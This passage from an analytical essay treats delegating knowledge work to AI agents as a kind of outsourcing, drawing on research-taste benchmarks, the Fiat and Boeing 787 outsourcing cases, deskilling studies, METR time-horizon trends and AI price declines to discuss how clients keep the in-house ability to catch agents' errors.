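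For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers agreed with 77% of these choices. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the worst agreed with 41%.

Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason is stronger evidence, but every tested model released after Fable 5 scored lower.

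Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

The human figure measures only agreement between researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out who was right. The schedule allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

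*TASTE* gives a reason to doubt that a track record on checkable tasks will carry over to work the buyer cannot judge. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet they performed near chance at choosing between proposals. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses in which AI now exceeds an expert baseline at directing its own experiments.

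*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that a client who can't judge research would be wrong to go by how well it reads. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research up to 2025, with what the same fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which found that the AI proposals came closest to the published papers in presentation, which is the quality a layperson can see best, and fell furthest behind in their chance of success.

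### A proof that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

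Nobody had to read it. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics certified the proof after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the library.
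- Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted every step.

One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years.

In a case like this, most of Wentworth's argument doesn't apply. The client doesn't have to pick a good supplier, because a stranger's proof would go through the same checks, and it can know the answer is correct without understanding it. But the client still has to specify the problem properly. If the formal statement had been subtly wrong, the computer would have accepted a valid proof of something else. A correct proof may also leave people without an explanation, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining this proof's new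 ideas.

Alignment researchers can use the same method on small, precise questions. But nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a powerful AI system to behave well, so a computer has nothing to check a proposed solution against.

### Checkable parts of ordinary work

Most ordinary knowledge work falls between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a prediction about how future AI will behave. A single job often has some parts that anyone can check and others that even experts would argue about.

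| Work | What the client can check | What is harder to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll software | Whether payslips match those from the old system | Whether it handles rare cases and keeps data secure |
| Financial forecast | Calculations and sources, and later the actual figures | Whether a wrong forecast was careless or unlucky |
| Legal advice | Whether the cited judgments exist | Whether there was a stronger argument |
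| Business strategy | Figures and quotations | Whether another strategy would have worked better |

Strategy is close to a pure credence good. If profits rise after a company follows a consultant's plan, they might have risen more under a different plan. An AI agent's plan has the same problem, and checking every quotation in it won't show whether another plan would have worked better.

Clients can sometimes ask for work in a form that is easier to judge. A retailer that wants to know whether to expand could ask an agent to forecast next quarter's sales in each of its 20 existing shops, and compare the forecasts with the results before asking about new locations. The test takes three months and covers only part of the question, since predicting sales at an existing shop is probably easier than at a new one. It would still expose an agent that writes persuasively about retail but can't forecast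 sales.

When part of the work can't be tested this way, the client needs someone who can judge it. Epoch AI could tell that none of the six models Hong tested met its standard because its own staff do that work. A client without such staff might have accepted the same reports.

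## Losing the in-house ability to catch errors

Retained capability is the skill a client keeps in-house to specify outsourced work, judge it and take it back if necessary. A hospital that outsources its payroll has some of this skill as long as a few of its staff can still work out a nurse's pay themselves. Those staff can explain the pay rules to the supplier, notice a wrong payslip and help a new supplier take over if the old one goes bankrupt.

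The hospital can lose this ability in several ways. A clerk who no longer calculates pay may forget how the overtime rules work. A clerk who joins after the outsourcing never learns them. The hospital may also lose the knowledge of how payroll depends on the rota system, even if it still employs people who know each system well, because nobody has had to make the two work together for years. Practice would probably refresh the first clerk's memory, but the new clerk needs teaching from the start, and somebody has to work out again how the two systems connect.

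### From less practice to dependence

Losing skill can make a client delegate more, which costs it more skill:

1. The client hands over the work, so its staff get less practice.
2. With less practice, they write vaguer specifications and miss more errors when they check the results.
3. The missed errors come to light later, when other work depends on them and they cost more to fix.
4. The client's staff can't fix them, so the client pays the supplier to do it and hands over more of the work.

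The delegation rule shows how much harm the second step can do. In the earlier example of an 8-hour job, the client caught 70% of serious errors. Suppose its staff get out of practice and catch only 30%, while everything else stays the same.

| | Client catches 70% | Client catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checking | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected rework | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | 3.60 | 8.40 |
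| Total hours | 6.74 | 11.46 |

Delegating the job now takes the client nearly three and a half hours longer than doing it in-house would have. But the staff who have forgotten how to check the work have probably become slower at doing it too. If they would now need 12 hours instead of 8, delegating still looks faster. The client would then be spending more time on the job than before it started delegating, but would save none by stopping.

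A client that gets worse at catching errors may also think the supplier has become more careful. For example, if 20 of every 100 jobs still contain a serious error but the client now catches 6 of them instead of 14, the supplier seems to be making fewer mistakes. Only errors that surface later, or that the client plants on purpose, would show that the client's checks have got worse.

### Engine makers, banks and carmakers

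A company can stop making something and still understand it. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied aircraft engine control systems and concluded that firms with complex products need to know more than they make. The technologies in a product develop at different speeds, which creates imbalances, and the parts affect one another unpredictably. A firm that understands the parts it buys can coordinate its suppliers when either problem arises.

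*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) uses the same joint research to compare two parts of the engine. Control systems went from hydraulic and mechanical technology to digital electronics, so engine makers had to decide how to manage a technology that was new to them. The external gearbox used fairly stable technology, and specialised suppliers designed and produced the part. Prencipe interviewed 12 people about the control system and 11 about the gearbox, and used patents from 1977 to 1996 to measure what each company knew about each part, whether or not it made that part. Patents are an imperfect measure because some companies patent more readily than others. They also show only that somebody in the company had the knowledge, not that this person had any say in checking the supplier's work.

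The change to digital controls may have been less abrupt than Brusoni and colleagues suggest. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, points out that electronic controls were already coming into use during the period Brusoni and colleagues classed as hydromechanical. This casts doubt on their account of when and why engine makers reorganised their dealings with suppliers, but less on their claim that a buyer has to understand what it buys.

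Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used survey and archival data to study how banks adopted the internet. Banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse in the market. Weigelt argues that they missed the chance to learn by doing, so they were less able to fit the new technology into the rest of the business. The harm was smaller for banks that already had experience with related technology.

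Banks with weak technical staff may have outsourced more because they had little choice. If so, they would have done badly even without outsourcing. The result for experienced banks fits both explanations. Similarly, Takeishi's *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor* found that when Japanese carmakers outsourced the design of a component, the outcome depended on what they knew about that component and how much.

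### How Fiat lost its component knowledge

The most detailed account of a firm losing this ability is about the Italian carmaker Fiat. *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) reports the findings of a 15-year research project there. Between 1997 and 2008, Zirpoli and Becker held 79 interviews, totaling about 145 hours, with managers and engineers at 19 companies, including 16 of Fiat's main suppliers.

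From 1996, Fiat gave suppliers much more design work. By the end of the decade, suppliers engineered up to 85% of the components in new models, measured by value. Fiat kept the design of engines, metal sheets, chassis and suspensions. For other major parts, such as dashboards, it no longer had design facilities, only engineers who dealt with the suppliers.

Fiat's engineers gradually lost their knowledge of the components and began to give suppliers vague, incomplete specifications. The parts then needed expensive redesign, which delayed projects. Fiat also found it hard to monitor suppliers' costs and quality, and some suppliers designed components to a higher standard than the car needed. One manager told researchers in 2006 that "you cannot integrate components performances you know very little about".

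Fiat's plan wrongly assumed that a car divides neatly into parts with standard connections. How a car rides and handles depends on many parts at once. Some of the trouble therefore came from dividing the work badly, and would have arisen even if Fiat's engineers had kept all their knowledge. But engineers who were still designing dashboards might have noticed sooner that the divisions were wrong.

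Fiat's managers blamed the company's strategy rather than its suppliers, which makes their account more believable than most. Fiat also had other problems, including a shrinking range of models, so design outsourcing can't fully explain why the company came close to bankruptcy in 2004.

### The Boeing 787

The best-known warning about lost capability came from a senior Boeing engineer. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, a paper for an internal company symposium, Hart-Smith (2001) argued that Boeing was outsourcing too much. The paper's example was the Douglas Aircraft Company, by then part of Boeing. Douglas had built its DC-8 airliner almost entirely at one plant but outsourced much of the later DC-10. According to Hart-Smith, the DC-10's suppliers made all the profits, and Douglas absorbed the cost overruns.

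Most of the paper is about money, but Hart-Smith also discussed skill. He pointed out that a specification for an outside supplier has to be more complete than one for a company's own factory, where colleagues can sort out an omission without lawyers. He asked how staff would learn to write such specifications once the company no longer made anything they could learn from. He also observed that mistakes cost the most when Boeing's own inspectors had missed a fault in a supplier's tool and approved it.

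Hart-Smith described how accounting could push a company to outsource even more. Outsourced work still needs people to write specifications, visit suppliers and fix parts that don't fit. Accountants charged these costs as overhead to the work that remained in-house, which made that work look expensive and so the next candidate for outsourcing. Suppose a company has ten jobs that cost 100 each, outsources five of them, and spends 50 managing the suppliers. If it spreads that 50 over the remaining five jobs, each appears to cost 110, even though they are done as efficiently as before.

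The engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Boeing still outsourced more of the work on its next airliner, the 787 Dreamliner. It had previously given suppliers detailed blueprints, but for the 787 it gave them less detailed specifications and had them draw up their own blueprints. Some suppliers passed the engineering on to subcontractors, according to the Los Angeles Times column *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, as quoted by Crooks and Liars. Some of the parts then didn't fit together, as Columbia Journalism Review also noted. The column itself credits Hart-Smith with foreseeing the higher costs.

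Boeing delivered the first 787 in September 2011, more than three years late. Outsourcing was one of several causes. The aircraft had a new kind of body, made largely of composite materials. Fasteners were in short supply, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for about eight weeks in 2008. Some suppliers couldn't produce parts fast enough, which could have happened no matter how much Boeing's own engineers knew.

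The problems that outsourcing did cause have two possible explanations. Much of the research literature attributes failures like the 787's to complexity and poor coordination among many companies. Zirpoli and Becker argue that this overlooks the role of learning by doing. The 787 can't show which explanation is right, because Boeing gave up detailed design and took on many more partners at the same time. Boeing also presumably still employed people who had designed earlier aircraft, so the case is better evidence of harm from not using a skill than from losing it.

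Aircraft makers have also outsourced successfully. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing and found results ranging from great success to severe delays and losses of quality.

### Learning a skill with AI's help

A client of AI agents needs people who can read the agents' work and find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still acquire that ability when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

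The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors and the smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

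Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
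| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who had the AI write everything were closest to a client delegating a whole job, and they finished fastest. The two who did almost the same but then asked about the code scored highest and took only about four and a half minutes longer. Two people are far too few to prove that asking questions raised their scores. They also chose their own approach, and people who are curious about code may learn more from it anyway.

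The assistant used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. This matters less than usual because GPT-4o could already do both tasks, and a better model would leave the programmer even less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with agents, which don't require the user to think through a series of questions. But the session lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Someone who used Trio at work for a month, with or without AI, would probably learn much more than any participant did.

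Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. Trials with 1,222 participants found that AI help improved people's immediate results but harmed their later work without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. By contrast, in a supervised experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), those with access to an AI assistant scored higher on a later test without it and kept most of the gain a week later. People who had the AI explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

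The experiments' results are therefore more consistent on how people should use AI than on whether they should use it. In each experiment, the people who had AI do the work for them learned least, and doing the work is also what a client pays an agent for.

### Doctors who stopped using AI

A study of Polish doctors suggests that experienced people can lose skill too. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths, some of which could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without this software at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

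The 19 doctors were all experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients instead of 145.

Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the fall may have other causes. The centres may have seen different patients in the later months, or used the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

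Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

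| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they got it. The experienced doctors' results barely changed in any phase. Individually, six of the 13 found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed the same.

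Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when they measured performance. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore wear off after people stop using AI. If so, the Polish results would be more relevant to a firm that uses agents every day.

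The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors gained nothing from the software, so they had little reason to start relying on it. Three of the less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

In both studies the doctors still performed every procedure themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. A client who hands a whole job to an agent gets much less practice. But spotting a polyp on video is a perceptual skill, and knowledge of a company's pay rules may fade at a different rate.

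### Where the next reviewers come from

Newcomers often learn a trade by doing its simplest jobs, which are also the easiest to hand to an agent. Epoch AI, for example, has partly automated a basic chart-making task. This saves staff time, but a new designer might have learned from that task what the organisation considers a good chart.

If a firm stops hiring graduates, its ability to check work could take years to decline. Suppose a software company has 20 people who can review difficult changes. Two leave each year, and a new graduate needs five years to learn to do this work. If the company stops hiring graduates today, those already in training will replace the people who leave for the next five years, and nothing will seem wrong. After that, it will lose two reviewers a year. Even if it starts hiring again as soon as it notices the loss, it will have lost ten of the 20 before the first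 new graduate is ready.

Hiring experienced reviewers from elsewhere works for one company, but not if its competitors have also stopped training people and are looking for the same reviewers. Outside reviewers also wouldn't know how the company's own systems fit together.

In 2026, LeadDev described some workplaces that were hiring fewer offshore developers and using AI instead. Its report covers only those workplaces and doesn't show how many of the developers they didn't hire would have been beginners. Hiring also depends on interest rates and demand, so even a general drop in junior jobs would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

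Volunteer projects face a similar problem. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) concerns Google Summer of Code, a programme in which newcomers contribute to open-source software with a mentor's guidance. The paper says generative AI is disrupting this route into open source and argues that mentors now matter more. A mentor's time is well spent if a newcomer becomes a maintainer, but much less so if the newcomer only passes the mentor's comments to an agent.

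### When a lost skill does little harm

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Accountants rarely add up long columns by hand, and Shen and Tamkin themselves expect remembering the exact syntax of a programming language to matter less. A firm that insisted on preserving every skill would gain little from delegating.

Firms can even suffer from holding on to old skills. Prencipe describes conflicting findings on how companies that make their own parts cope with changes in technology. Harrigan found in the 1980s that such companies could get stuck with obsolete abilities, and did better if they could switch between outside suppliers. Afuah (2001) found that computer makers coped better with a new type of processor if they made it themselves. A company may therefore need to learn the new technology, but this doesn't justify continuing to practise the old one.

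A more reliable agent can also make up for a client that catches fewer errors. In the 8-hour job, a client that catches only 30% of errors should still delegate if the share of deliveries with a serious error falls from the assumed 20% to below about 12%. At 5%, delegating would take about 5.1 hours, less than it did when the client was at its best. Models are improving quickly, so agents could become this reliable in many kinds of work.

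However, the client would have to know that the error rate had fallen, and it can't tell this from the number of errors its own staff catch. For payroll, it could compare payslips with those from the old system. To check a strategy or a security review, it would need the judgement it had allowed to fade.

A client might pay somebody else for that judgement. In the 8-hour job, if an outside reviewer who catches 70% of errors replaced the client's own check, the review would be worth up to the cost of about three and a quarter hours of the client's labour. Outside review should work well for general skills, such as checking whether code is secure, but it works less well for knowledge of how one client's systems fit together. Fiat's suppliers knew far more than Fiat about dashboards, but a dashboard specialist would not necessarily know how the part would affect the rest of a Fiat. The client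 must also be able to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. If the reviewer is a second AI, it may miss the same errors as the first.

Some of the evidence about AI covers very short periods, such as an hour in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and a few months in Poland. The Norwegian trial ran for about three and a half years, but its doctors had AI in only one of the three phases and never handed over the whole job. None of these studies tested what happens when a department delegates most of its work for five years. People may become better at supervising agents, or their skills may decline much further. Fiat's trouble built up over about that length of time, which is a reason for concern, but Fiat had no assistant that could explain the dashboards it had stopped designing, quickly and as often as needed.

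### Keeping enough skill in-house

Toyota avoided Fiat's problem by never giving up its own knowledge. Zirpoli and Becker cite research showing that Toyota involved suppliers heavily in design but kept developing important component technology itself. This was expensive, and Fiat could not copy it. A Fiat manager said that by the time the company wanted its skills back, it had "no money and no time".

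From 2005, Fiat chose more carefully which skills to rebuild. It considered how much each part affected the qualities customers cared about and how closely the part depended on the rest of the car.

| | Small effect on what customers value | Large effect on what customers value |
|---|---|---|
| Depends little on the rest of the car | Supplier designs it from a broad specification (air conditioning) | Supplier designs it from a very detailed specification (brakes) |
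| Depends heavily on the rest of the car | Fiat and the supplier design it together (safety system) | Fiat designs it (suspension and handling) |

Fiat still had too few engineers to design the most important parts of every car, so they designed the main systems of one model in each market segment. Suppliers could then use that model, known as the template, as a guide for designing later ones in the segment. Fiat also wrote a new kind of contract that paid suppliers to teach its engineers specific things.

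The results were good, but they are hard to attribute to the engineers' learning. Fiat developed the Bravo in 18 months, eight months less than the Stilo on which it was based, but a car based on an existing model should take less time regardless. Zirpoli and Becker offer more convincing evidence in the record development times they report for the template models, but by then Fiat had also appointed a new chief executive and a new head of technology.

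Close contact with suppliers was no substitute for doing the work. Zirpoli and Becker found that engineers who spent their time on project management, without deep technical discussions, learned little even when they sat next to the supplier's engineers. *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about a European carmaker that outsourced whole systems, adds that watching technical developments from a distance may not keep a company's knowledge of components up to date. An employee who only briefs agents and approves their results may be in a similar position.

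Fiat's rotation suggests that clients of AI agents could preserve their ability to catch errors by occasionally doing a job without the agent. If doing one job in ten is enough to keep the client's detection rate at 70%, the average job takes about 6.87 hours instead of 6.74, or roughly eight minutes more. Letting the rate fall to 30% would add more than four and a half hours. Nobody has measured how much practice is enough, but even if the client had to do half the jobs itself, the average would be 7.37 hours, still well below the average at a 30% detection rate.

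The staff should take turns at these jobs so that more than one person stays in practice. They may also need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even after a strict warning. The participants were paid crowdworkers, but employees with a deadline might also break the rule.

Hart-Smith proposed that Boeing keep its skills by filling spare capacity with other work, even if unrelated, instead of closing it down. This keeps people and equipment in use, but it preserves skills only if the other work exercises them.

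Taking work back is the most drastic remedy. After the 787's troubles, Boeing executive Jim Albaugh said in an interview quoted by Daily Kos, "We went too much with outsourcing." He wanted to return to a more prudent level. In a comment on the MIT Sloan Management Review article, a reader who runs workshops on managing suppliers described an energy distributor that outsourced engineering and then had to take back its work on high-tension cables and transformers. The company noticed the problem only because its spending in that area had risen so much.

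A client could get an earlier warning by having its staff do an occasional job without the agent. If a job that used to take them 8 hours now takes 10, taking the work back has already become harder, even if everything the agent delivers still looks fine.

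## Where AI agents differ from outside suppliers

Lessons from failed outsourcing apply to AI agents only if the agents resemble outside suppliers in the ways that made projects fail. They differ in at least ten ways that matter, and only some of these differences help the client.

| Difference | Failure it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt takes minutes and costs little | Incomplete specifications | Less serious |
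| An agent replies at once, at any hour, in the client's language | Misunderstandings caused by distance | Less serious |
| An agent can read all the client's files | Missing client-specific knowledge | Less serious if somebody wrote the knowledge down |
| Better models arrive every few months | Lack of general skill | Less serious |
| An agent produces more than people can read | Missed errors | More serious |
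| Copies of one model share their mistakes | Missed errors | Easier to find, but more harmful if nobody looks |
| An agent may forget what the client taught it | Repeated teaching | More serious for unwritten knowledge |
| The model can change without the client's consent | Dependence on the supplier | More serious |
| An agent has no colleague at the client's office | Tacit requirements | More serious |
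| Usually nobody else pays for bad work | Opportunism and carelessness | More serious |

### Cheap second attempts

An agent can redo rejected work cheaply, so the client can leave part of the specification to trial and error. Agents are also typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Retrying a failed task has limited value, because an agent that fails once is likely to fail again. METR tested an agent using GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to the limit of what the agent could do. Over repeated runs, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The table uses an assumed success rate of 50% for the tasks with mixed results.

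| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts were independent | Chance with METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models can do much longer tasks, but they probably show a similar pattern near their own limits. After two bad results, a client should usually change the brief or the model instead of asking for a third attempt. The client also has to be able to recognise a good attempt, since ten versions of a strategy memo don't help if it can't tell which is best.

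Spinellis warns in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that low prices can also encourage clients to delegate tasks that weren't worth doing. Somebody still has to read an unnecessary report, even if it costs almost nothing to produce.

### Short distances and open files

An agent replies within seconds at any hour, so asking and answering takes far less time than it did between FINANCE and its suppliers in India. This should reduce misunderstandings caused by slow exchanges. But time zones were only part of the problem, because people in the same office also notice things that neither side thought to ask about.

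Language barriers mostly disappear with AI agents, but fluent writing can hide misunderstandings. A client who is confused by a supplier's awkward email will probably ask what it means, whereas a well-written message doesn't prompt that question. Spinellis points out that managers have learned to recognise inexperience and evasion in people, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning that starts from a false premise.

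Access to files could greatly reduce the work of transferring knowledge. On INTERCHANGE, about 60% of the knowledge was on paper. An agent could have read that part quickly, but FINANCE would still have had to explain the other 40%. That 40% probably took up a larger share of the teaching, since people can read a manual on their own but have to be told what a colleague knows but hasn't written down.

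### How quickly the agents improve

METR measures AI progress using time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent on each task six times, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

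In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The figures for the new tasks may be even less certain, because the human times for them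 are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

A pilot experiment gives a rough estimate of how much time a better model can save its users. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was one task with a clear numerical score, so the gain may be smaller on work that is harder to measure.

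Human suppliers improve too, but partly by getting to know the client, as the experienced team on CORPACCESS had. A new AI model has more general skill than the old one but no more information about FINANCE. Rapid progress in AI should therefore help most with projects that fail because the work is technically difficult, and less with projects like FRONTEND, where the main difficulty was learning the client's rules.

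### What a time horizon means for a client's own work

An agent with a 27-hour time horizon at 50% reliability fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. This does not mean that it can work alone for 27 hours, or that a client can safely hand over any job that takes a person less time. METR (2026) explained that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

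METR bases its human times on people who are new to the task. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, because the instructions contain everything needed to do the task. Suppose a fault in a bank's billing system would take a newcomer ten hours to fix, but the bank's own programmer can fix it in two because she knows where to look. An agent with a ten-hour horizon on such work would have an even chance of fixing it. The bank might expect the agent to handle jobs that take its programmer ten hours, but the job it has an even chance of fixing takes her only two.

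A time horizon thus roughly compares an agent with an outside supplier on its first day, working from complete written instructions. It doesn't measure how well an agent would learn unwritten rules over several months. None of METR's tasks in January involved going back and forth with a person, so the horizons did not measure how well an agent handles a client who changes its mind.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that the company's own staff delegate to agents, and its results are less impressive than METR's. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

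*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google.

People disagree about how to interpret the gap. Part of it may arise because the two sets of tasks were timed against different people. If OpenAI's researchers judge a task's length by how long it would take them, their three-hour task might take one of METR's newcomers a whole day or more. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolated from a different index of AI ability, not measured directly. Even allowing for both, a client that planned its delegation from the headline time horizon would probably be disappointed.

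Work that requires judgement is harder still. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too. METR rated the best designs from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it.

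Doubling an agent's time horizon also doesn't halve the client's work. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, as METR points out, and each failure will take longer to sort out. If a client used to step in ten times for ten minutes each and now steps in five times for half an hour each, the total rises from 100 minutes to 150, though the agent may also be doing far more work.

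### What falling prices save

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by about 66% a quarter. Two years later, they fall by about 32% a quarter.

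These savings apply to a fixed level of ability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given level of ability fell about five- to tenfold a year, but the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A client that always switches to the best model may therefore pay more each year. Udinmwen reports that some leading AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

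Lowering the price of AI also does not reduce the client's own work. In the earlier example of an 8-hour job, delegating took 6.74 hours of the client's time, excluding the agent's fee. If the fee equals the cost of one hour of the client's time, the total is 7.74 hours. A 13-fold fall in price would reduce the total to about 6.82 hours, and no further fall could reduce it below 6.74. Halving the agent's chance of a serious error from 0.2 to 0.1 would save about twice as much as the 13-fold price cut, reducing the total to 5.87 hours at the old price.

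Similarly, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes retries and a person's time to approve the result. Another reader asked how much investors were subsidising AI prices by covering AI companies' losses. If they are, a client that gives up its own staff because agents are cheap risks having to pay more later.

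### More output and shared mistakes

A supplier with 20 programmers can produce only so much work in a week, which also limits how much the client has to check. Spinellis observes that an agent can make thousands of changes in the time a person takes to make one. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output outgrew the number of people available to review it. Spinellis recommends technical controls that don't depend on anyone's attention, including restricted access, spending limits, automated tests and easily reversible actions. A client could also limit how far an agent gets before someone checks its work. For example, an agent that has to email 20,000 customers could send the first 20 and wait for approval.

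Speed is especially risky when every copy of the agent makes the same mistake. Spinellis warns that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors. Suppose 1,000 payslips depend on one overtime rule. If a firm divides them equally among 20 clerks and one clerk misreads the rule, 50 payslips are wrong. If 20 copies of an AI agent do the work and all misread the rule, all 1,000 are wrong.

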